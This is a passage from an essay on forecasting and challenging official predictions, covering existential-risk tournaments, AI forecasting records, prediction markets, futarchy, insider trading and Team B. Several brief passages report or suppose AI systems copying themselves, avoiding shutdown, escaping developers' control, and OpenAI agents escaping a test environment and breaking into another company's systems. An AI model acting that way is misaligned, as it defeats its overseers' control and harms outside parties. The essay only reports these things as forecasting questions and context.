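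These results concern near-term events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues say in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most of the evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions up to two years ahead. Even for such events, forecasters' track record varies by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas where mistakes matter most.

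### A tournament about human extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams. Some forecasts ran to 2100, too late to wait for the outcomes before awarding prizes, so the organisers also rewarded people for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

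| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI (AI experts only) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI experts only) | 3% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

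Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was too little. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants described more ordinary obstacles, such as arguing in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates and sometimes waiting more than a week for replies. One reader pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a neutral sample. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

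In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an official should be wary of any very small probability until somebody has asked for it in more than one way.

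The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, so their forecasts get Brier penalties of about 0.95 and 0.84. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

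The experts' higher expectations for climate technology did not make their forecasts more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending current trends.

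The correlations between accuracy on these questions and views on extinction risk were all close to zero. An official therefore can't take the experts' better record on AI benchmarks as proof that their estimate of extinction risk is better too.

### Opponents who look for a test together

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with an adversarial collaboration to find what evidence would change the participants' minds. Eleven people sceptical of AI catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They had to summarise each other's views in regular video calls, and they did this well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for what followed.

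The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, but this overstates the effect of the discussion. Of the six people in that group who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

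The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change someone's estimate of the danger. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Rosenberg and colleagues measured each crux by how much they expected the answer to change people's estimates, because asking about an alarming event that almost certainly won't happen changes them little on average.

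Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and a crux a 20 per cent chance of coming true. They would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 3.37 per cent if the crux came true and lower it to 0.41 per cent if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two figures must average 1 per cent (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41), or the person should have changed their estimate already. For at least half the people in each group, the best question they found was about this informative.

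One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress produced no such system. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

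The two groups mostly had different cruxes, meaning questions whose answers could change their forecasts. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about whether AI would seek power or help to develop lethal technologies. Both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. When the organisers asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30 per cent.

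This study was worth doing, but it was small and the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so it can't show how experts in general respond to argument. The groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 100, but they didn't necessarily disagree about what to do. One sceptic thought a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most people dying should lead to the same policies, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". It would be useful to ask the same 22 people the same questions again now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

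### Who has been right about AI so far?

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median expert's middle estimate for the year of agreement was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

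The panel's own opinion will settle that question, which makes it resolvable but also makes it partly a forecast of what experts will say. An early version of the institute's first report presented one result as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the institute had asked what share of the panel would later say that such progress had happened. The institute corrected the report after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

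The same survey asked for the longest task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. While people were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, so by 8 May AI had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

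Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still predicted progress that was too slow. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

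Todd also forecast many of these things, and reports the forecasts that were wrong. Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of finding such a solution by the end of 2027, and expected it to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94 per cent. Most forecasters did better on the economy, having expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

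This record is useful, but the many misses are weaker evidence about the groups than they appear. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and most of the misses have one cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and people did not know whether the faster trend would last. If it had faded, the same cautious forecasters would have looked right on nearly every question. Shorter-term forecasts were also more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The exception was a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62 per cent and AI reached 82.

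Superforecasters tend to assume that the world changes slowly. This assumption helps them forecast elections and ceasefires, and it made them less wrong than the experts about hydrogen, but it has made their AI forecasts much worse. They seem to be correcting for this. When rating how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, superforecasters on the panel raised their average by 0.39 points in nine months, while experts raised theirs by 0.20. A ministry that wants forecasts about AI should therefore look for people with a good record on AI, and give much less weight to a record on foreign affairs.

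### What ten quiet years can show

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 3 per cent. If ten years pass without one, the first expert's estimate gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) and the second's gave it 74 per cent (0.97¹⁰), so the result favours the lower estimate by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. Someone who had trusted both experts equally would now think the first had a 55 per cent chance of being the right one to trust. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take about 113 years without a catastrophe.

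The Brier score would barely distinguish the two experts. They would receive penalties of 0.0001 and 0.0009 for each year without a catastrophe. A single ordinary question on which one said 60 per cent and the other 65 would separate their scores more than the whole decade of these forecasts. A catastrophe would separate them more clearly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find.

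Leading indicators can speed this up. These are earlier, more common events that should become more frequent if the danger is real. Suppose both experts agree that every catastrophe should come with about ten near misses, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control and doing limited damage. The first expert then expects a near miss in 10 per cent of years and the second in 30 per cent. Ten years without one would favour the first expert by about 12 to 1 (0.9¹⁰/0.7¹⁰).

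All of that gain depends on the experts agreeing about the ratio. If a sceptic thinks that near misses mostly lead companies to fix their systems, a run of them will reassure the sceptic and alarm the other side. In the adversarial collaboration, each group's best indicators often meant little to the other. Companies may also prefer not to report their near misses. An agency could help a lot by getting both camps to agree in advance on a few indicators and write down what each result would imply, and by requiring companies to disclose the data.

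### Two forecasts published for attack

In April 2025 two teams published opposing accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research in 2027 and soon far exceed human ability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly.

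Kokotajlo's team published the models behind their dates and offered prizes for rival scenarios. That June, a blogger writing as titotal published a detailed critique of one of the models. In it, the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling, and each doubling may take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, any number of doublings fits within 60 months (6/(1 − 0.9)). In the model, AI can therefore handle tasks of unlimited length within five years, almost regardless of how capable it is today. The team replied, made changes and later built a new model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), they said their forecasts had become slightly earlier and promised regular revisions.

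*AI 2027* also gives dates, so other people can score it. Todd cites the team's estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, so something due after 18 months has taken between 20 and 26. That makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. But events so far have tested only the early part of the scenario, which mostly extends existing trends, and not the part in which AI improves itself until humans can no longer control it. Revising a forecast in public is fair only if the old version stays available, as this one has, because otherwise an author can always claim to have been nearly right.

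*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to score, because a claim about decades can still be true after many surprises. AI's rapid progress in mathematics doesn't refute it, since Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's abilities to advance faster than their use. Their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections is easier to check.

Recent results cast doubt on that prediction. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. In a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in spring 2025. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found to be well within the range of chance. A team of all 274 systems did much worse, so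 selecting the best forecasters matters for AI systems as well as for people. Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that a draw is not a meaningful win, but the dispute would be easier to settle if they had specified what margin would count as one.

Late in 2025, members of the two teams published a list of points they agreed on. They accepted, for example, that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if they came soon. Both wanted AI companies to be more open and to accept audits. Like the lists of agreed facts that Mazur drew up for the New York power lines, this one showed governments which policies made sense whichever side was right.

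Cheap AI forecasters could make official predictions much easier to challenge, since a company or a member of parliament can get a second opinion in minutes without hiring a team of superforecasters. But a minister deciding whether to withdraw a product needs to know what will happen if it stays on sale and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander lists conditional forecasts like these first among the things researchers have yet to test. They are also hard to score, because once the minister has chosen, nobody finds out what the other choice would have led to.

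## Can betting markets challenge official forecasts and plans?

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts on future events. Suppose a contract pays £1 if a new reactor opens by December and nothing otherwise. If it sells for 30 pence, the market's rough estimate of the chance is 30 per cent. An engineer who knows that the reactor's concrete has cracked can bet against it without applying to a committee or persuading a panel. The engineer makes a profit if the reactor opens late and loses the stake if it opens on time. The risk of losing money discourages people who don't believe their own objections, but it also discourages people who can't afford to lose.

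Betting markets have a good record on ordinary questions. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, with 964 polls from five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74 per cent of the time. Some companies have tested markets against their official forecasts. In the late 1990s, small groups of staff at Hewlett-Packard bet on the company's sales, and the market prices were more accurate than the official forecast in six cases out of eight. At Ford, a staff market's forecasts of weekly car sales had squared errors about a quarter lower than those of the company's experts.

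### Paying for an answer

Many of the questions officials care about attract few traders, so an engineer who wants to bet on a reactor may find nobody to take the other side. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Monkey's Paw Curls* (2026) reports that sport makes up 81 per cent of monthly trading on Kalshi and 37 per cent on Polymarket, the two largest exchanges.

The economist Robin Hanson designed a way round this. In Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, and more fully in Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, a sponsor pays for a program that always offers a price. Let *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on be the number of contracts that traders hold on each outcome, each paying 1 if that outcome happens. The program calculates

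*C* = *b* ln(Σ exp(*qᵢ*/*b*)),

and charges each trader the amount by which their purchase raises *C*. The price of an outcome is its own exponential term divided by the sum of them all. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

In a market on a yes-or-no question with *b* = 100, both prices start at 50 per cent and *C* starts at 100 ln 2, or 69.3. A trader who thinks the chance is 80 per cent buys 138.6 "yes" contracts, which raises the price to 80 per cent and *C* to 100 ln 5, or 160.9. The purchase costs the difference, 91.6. If the event happens, the contracts pay 138.6, a profit of 47, and if it doesn't, the trader loses the 91.6. At the trader's estimate of 80 per cent, the expected profit is about 19. Raising the price to 90 per cent would cut that to about 15. The trader's expected profit is highest when they stop at the probability they believe,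 just as an honest forecast gets the best expected Brier score.

The sponsor of this market can lose at most 69.3, no matter how many people trade. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* describes *b* as what the sponsor pays for information, which then becomes public. A company has little reason to pay for information that its rivals can read for free, so governments may have to sponsor markets on public dangers.

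### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

Hanson would also use markets to choose policies, a system he calls *futarchy*. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) proposes that voters elect representatives who define a measure of national welfare, and that traders bet on which policies will raise it. For a product that criminals might misuse, voters would decide how bad misuse is compared with losing the product, and traders would estimate how likely misuse is.

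A government could choose policies using a *decision market*, a betting market whose prices estimate what will happen if a given option is chosen. Suppose officials score national welfare from 0 to 100. Traders buy one contract that pays an amount equal to the score if the government adopts a policy, and another that pays the same amount if it doesn't. Once the government chooses, it refunds every bet on the other option. If the first contract trades at 62 and the second at 58, the government adopts the policy.

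Somebody still has to choose the proposals and measure the results. Hanson suggested limiting the number of proposals with a $100,000 fee, which Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, thought would shut many people out. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson calls for independent measurement agencies whose figures other institutions can't influence, and for courts that can strike down some changes to the definition of welfare. These bodies would hold a good deal of power, since harm to anything they don't measure wouldn't count against a policy.

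### The selection problem

The refunds cause a more technical difficulty. Suppose half of a company's new AI systems are sound, each worth 100 to the public, and the other half are flawed and worth 0. The company tests each system just before launch and cancels 80 per cent of the flawed ones, but traders can't see the tests. Out of 100 systems, it launches 50 sound ones and 10 flawed ones, so a contract that is refunded if there is no launch is worth about 83 (100 × 50/60). Launching every system would be worth an average of only 50 per system.

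The traders correctly priced launches that pass the company's tests at 83. But suppose the alternative is an older system worth 60. If a minister saw that price and ordered the company to launch regardless of its tests, the result would be worth 10 less on average than using the older system.

A betting market's prices can show what tends to accompany a decision without showing what the decision would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, gives an example. Suppose Americans are more likely to elect Hillary Clinton if Kim Jong-un is still in power, and nuclear war is also more likely if he is. Bets on war would then cost more in the market that assumes a Clinton victory, even if she would do nothing to cause a war.

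Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, accepts that the bias exists but thinks it is rare. It arises when somebody decides using information that appeared after traders set prices. His main remedies are to let prices make the decision directly, or to let people with the decision-maker's private information trade. He would also announce the moment of decision and measure prices over a short period just before it. If the AI company's testers could bet, the price of a system they knew to be flawed would fall towards 0 before anyone relied on it.

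The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, replies that letting prices decide is not enough. Suppose traders bet on two coins landing heads, and the organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects somebody to find out which kind B is should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will win; otherwise, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

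Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and, 24 hours before trading closed, revealed what coin B was. Until then, traders priced B far above A. Dynomight accepts that prices were right by the close, but describes a version in which the decision could come on any day and prices would stay wrong throughout. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that in both versions traders set prices before the truth about B could come out and affect the decision. He says it seems feasible to avoid this order in practice. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would add a third option, "wait", and hold a new market at each moment the decision could be made.

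That answer works well for a ministry that can fix a date and reveal what it knows beforehand, but poorly for a dangerous technology. If a safety test fails an hour after trading closes, the company should cancel the launch, and once traders expect that, the bias returns.

### Deciding at random

Random decisions remove the bias because they carry no hidden information. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5 per cent of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise adopt. This would improve the price for leaving things as they are. It would not correct the 83 in the AI example, because the company would still launch only systems that had passed its tests.

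To correct that price, the company would have to launch some randomly chosen systems regardless of their test results. If it did this with 5 per cent of systems and bets counted for every launch, the price would fall only to about 81. It would fall to 50 if bets counted only for the random launches. Either way, the company would knowingly release a flawed system one time in fifty, a risk nobody should accept for an engineered virus.

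The theory of decision markets leads to the same trade-off. Suppose a ministry will fund whichever of two vaccines has the higher market price. Vaccine A is correctly priced at 90 per cent. Vaccine B is priced at 30 per cent, but one trader knows that its chance of working is 60 per cent. If the ministry funds A, bets on B are refunded and the trader earns nothing. So the trader raises B to 60 per cent and bets against A until its price falls below B's. If nobody corrects this in time, the ministry funds B, bets on A are refunded, and the trader expects to make about 19 from the bet on B (with *b* = 100). *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that this can happen in certain decision markets even when the trader doesn't care which option wins.

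*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that choosing partly at random can restore the reward for honesty, because bets against A may then pay out. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the ministry must then sometimes pick an option it expects to be worse.

Some decisions can be made at random without much harm. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a market in which people bet on whether published studies would hold up if other researchers repeated them. In the simplest version, each study has a 5 per cent chance of being repeated. The organisers call off bets on the rest and multiply the remaining payoffs by 20 to compensate. At worst, repeating a randomly chosen study wastes some laboratory time.

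### What organisations have found

Most attempts at futarchy have been in organisations that run on blockchains, where members hold tokens and usually vote on proposals. MetaDAO has used decision markets since 2023, comparing the price of its token if a proposal passes with the price if it fails. In 2025 Optimism used a play-money market to choose five projects for grants, while its usual committee chose separately. The traders greatly overestimated how much the projects would grow.

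These trials show that an organisation can operate a decision market, but they give little evidence on whether it decides better than a board would. Five grants are too few to judge by, and a token's price can rise with the rest of the cryptocurrency market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists ways a proposer can push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without making the organisation more valuable, and concludes that human reviewers must screen proposals. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) adds that a few people may end up choosing the question and the values built into it, even if the members approve the result.

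### Can someone buy the price?

Defenders of betting markets usually argue that anyone who pushes a price away from the truth gives other traders a chance to profit by correcting it. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites earlier research in which would-be manipulators made prices more accurate by attracting informed traders. This correction happens only if informed traders notice the error and have money to spare.

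Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how easily prices can be manipulated in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money. They randomly pushed each price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5, or left it alone. The initial 10-point gap between the first two groups was still 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. Markets with more traders closed a third of the gap in a week, compared with 17 per cent in markets with fewer traders. A second experiment with contracts redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

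This is strong evidence that small, plausible distortions can last in thin markets. It is weaker evidence about markets with thousands of traders, because the average market had only 27 when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bet. For large markets, the problem is that much of the evidence for accuracy comes from exchanges that strictly limited how much each person could bet, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). The paper simulates what one rich, biased trader can do when other traders partly follow the price.

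Under the scoring rule, if the true chance is 50 per cent and *b* is 100, a company that pushes the price to 80 loses about 22 on average each time somebody corrects it. If a favourable decision is worth 50,000 to the company, it can afford to do this about two thousand times. A sponsor who wants to rely on the price therefore has to spend in proportion to what others stand to gain from distorting it.

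Fear of manipulation helped end the best-known official experiment. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency planned a Policy Analysis Market on political and military events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Some critics feared that terrorists would place bets to draw attention away from their real targets, but Rasooly and Rozzi note that the market would not have let anyone bet on where or when an attack would happen. The economist Joseph Stiglitz made a better objection, that a market with few participants could give "a false sense of security". His objection was never tested because the market was cancelled before trading began.

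### Distant events and the end of the world

Long waits distort prices even when nobody is trying to manipulate the market. Suppose a contract pays £1 if an AI catastrophe happens within ten years, and it trades at 10 pence. A sceptic certain there will be no catastrophe can buy the opposite contract for 90 pence and collect £1 in ten years, a return of about 1 per cent a year. If a savings account pays 4 per cent, the sceptic will not bet. The catastrophe contract could rise to about 32 pence before betting against it beat the savings account. Paying interest on stakes would remove most of this distortion, though traders would still have to wait a decade to learn whether they were right.

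Paying interest does not fix markets on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. A contract that pays out only if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its buyer, so its price should be close to zero whether traders think the chance is 1 per cent or 50. A sceptic can get round this by paying first, as the economist Bryan Caplan did in a 2017 bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to kill everyone. Suppose a sceptic hands over £100 now and the pessimist promises to repay £200 in ten years if the world is still here. With interest at 4 per cent, a pessimist who puts the chance of extinction above 26 per cent expects to gain from the deal. But the sceptic has to trust someone who expects never to have to repay, and that is hard to arrange among thousands of strangers.

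Markets are more useful for smaller events that can give early warning. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* finds the clearest benefit in monitoring risks such as measles outbreaks and bank failures. A market on how many AI systems will escape their developers' control next year would resolve soon, and the winners would survive to be paid. But like any leading indicator, it would do little to resolve disagreements about what such escapes imply.

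### Betting on secrets

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan the operation, began betting on it on Polymarket in the days before. Prosecutors say he bet about $33,000 and made a profit of about $410,000. The Public's Radio's *U.S. soldier charged with suspected Polymarket insider trading over Maduro raid* reported that these were the first criminal charges in the United States over prediction market bets. A judge set the trial for December, according to Law360's *Soldier's Maduro Raid Betting Case Set For December Trial*.

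In May prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with using the company's confidential data to win about $1.2 million on Polymarket in late 2025. He had risked about $2.75 million, according to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. In September an employee of the accountancy firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over bets on companies the firm audited (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*).

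The known cases may be a small part of the total. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and identified 1,950 that may have traded on secret information, though some may have been lucky or skilful. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that open trading records help to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Journalists and bloggers did notice the Maduro bets within days, but Van Dyke had already withdrawn most of the money.

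Insider trading is awkward for supporters of betting markets because inside knowledge often makes prices accurate. Hanson's remedy for the selection problem depends on insiders being free to trade. A market could pay an engineer at an AI company for revealing that its safeguards don't work, even if the company would rather not know. But the same engineer could bet that the safeguards will fail and then leave the fault unfixed. A sudden rise in the price of a bet on a military raid could also warn the target. To get the information without these dangers, an exchange would have to ban trading by anyone who can bring about the event and anyone whose secrets could get people killed.

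### Who holds the authority?

Anyone may bet, but a small minority sets most prices. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that traders with more than 5,000 trades on Kalshi were 0.2 per cent of users but traded 78.7 per cent of the money. They earned 1.5 per cent on what they traded, while people who had traded only once lost 56 per cent. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) similarly found that 1 per cent of accounts did 79.2 per cent of the trading.

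The influence of a few heavy traders is mostly good for accuracy. Traders who keep misjudging events lose money and influence, unlike many official forecasters who do the same. Heavy traders also bet against one another, and a newcomer who knows better can profit at their expense. They are therefore a less worrying authority than a single minister, as long as they compete and nobody is required to act on the price.

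Futarchy removes that second protection. Traders are not accountable to anyone for the policies their bets put into effect, and people harmed by those policies can object only if they find money to bet. Someone who made a fortune elsewhere can keep buying influence even after many wrong forecasts. Whoever writes the questions, defines welfare and rules on the outcome still makes the most important choices.

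A government can get most of the benefit of a betting market by treating the price as a criticism it must answer. It could sponsor a market on each major official forecast and publish the largest bets. If the price stayed more than, say, 15 percentage points from the official figure for two weeks, an independent reviewer would have to examine the evidence and publish a reply. Someone who manipulated the price would then spend money on bets only to cause an unnecessary review. The engineer who knew about the cracked concrete could use the market to force someone to look at it.

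## Does organised dissent inside an institution work?

An engineer who knows that concrete has cracked will usually tell a manager before considering a bet on it. Some organisations try to use such disagreement by appointing someone to argue against their plans or by giving staff a formal way to object. Either method can reveal a mistake before outsiders find it, but the organisation usually picks the critic or judges the criticism itself.

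### Appointing a critic

For centuries the Catholic Church appointed an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, to argue against making someone a saint. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested a version of this on small groups of MBA students who had to recommend a strategy for a business. In some groups, half the members proposed a plan and the other half attacked it without offering an alternative. Other groups held a structured debate, called dialectical inquiry, in which the second half built a rival plan from opposite assumptions. The remaining groups talked until they agreed.

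Both kinds of conflict led to better recommendations than plain discussion did, and the structured debate was best at bringing out the assumptions behind a plan. But members of the discussion groups were happier with the result and keener to work together again, which matters to a company whose staff then have to carry out the plan.

Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. People who heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than people who heard only an expert's unchallenged advice. Schwenk found weaker evidence that structured debate beat unchallenged advice.

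The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-play could replace real disagreement. In experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues had one member of a group argue against the rest. Some groups believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenters had assigned the role. Groups facing a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas. People who heard an assigned devil's advocate tended to think up further reasons for what they already believed.

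Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in a 2002 study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they already preferred. A member who truly preferred another option reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

Part of the explanation may be that a sincere objection is itself evidence that a plan is flawed, even before anyone hears the reasons. An assigned advocate objects to every plan, so listeners learn only from the arguments. They can also assume that the advocate doesn't believe those arguments.

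These experiments were short, and a group with more ideas isn't necessarily right. Still, a manager who wants a plan criticised should first look for someone who already dislikes it. An appointed advocate is useful when nobody disagrees, or when those who do are afraid to say so. The role also gives junior staff an excuse to say what they think.

### Team B

In 1976 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) let outsiders challenge its estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. A board of outside advisers to the president had complained that the estimates were complacent. The complaint had some basis, because in the 1960s the agency had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. One CIA director refused the board's request for a rival assessment, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it.

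Three outside teams received the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. Two studied the technical questions of Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet leaders' aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired it. The organisers deliberately chose members known to take, in the words of the team's report, "a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agency did.

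Team B concluded that the agency had counted weapons carefully but had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war the way Americans did. The team believed those leaders wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

Some of the team's claims about weapons were wrong or poorly supported. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were about 235. The team also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that the navy might already have deployed such a system undetected. It is hard to disprove a threat if a lack of evidence can count in favour of it.

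The criticism of the agency's method has held up better. Analysts do tend to assume that foreigners reason as they do, and Warsaw Pact documents released after the cold war showed that its generals had planned to use nuclear weapons early in a European war. The documents don't show that Soviet leaders expected to win such a war. The agency's estimates may have been too low in the 1960s, but a 1989 CIA review found that those made from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Team B had pushed the agency towards overstating it even more.

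The exercise also suffered from pitting Pipes and his well-known colleagues against much younger CIA analysts. By most accounts Team B won the argument easily, but the result reflected debating experience more than the evidence on Soviet bombers. The official estimate that December was gloomier than those of earlier years. Someone leaked the story to the press weeks before Jimmy Carter took office. A Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the choice of members had largely determined Team B's findings in advance.

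A red team is supposed to be one-sided, so appointing hawks was a mistake only because no opposing team balanced them. Bush could have appointed a second team that thought the agency too pessimistic, and asked both for dated forecasts. The forecast of Backfire bomber numbers was wrong, but at least anyone could check it. The US energy secretary repeated Bush's mistake in 2025 with the Climate Working Group, whose five members all leaned the same way.

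### Channels for staff who disagree

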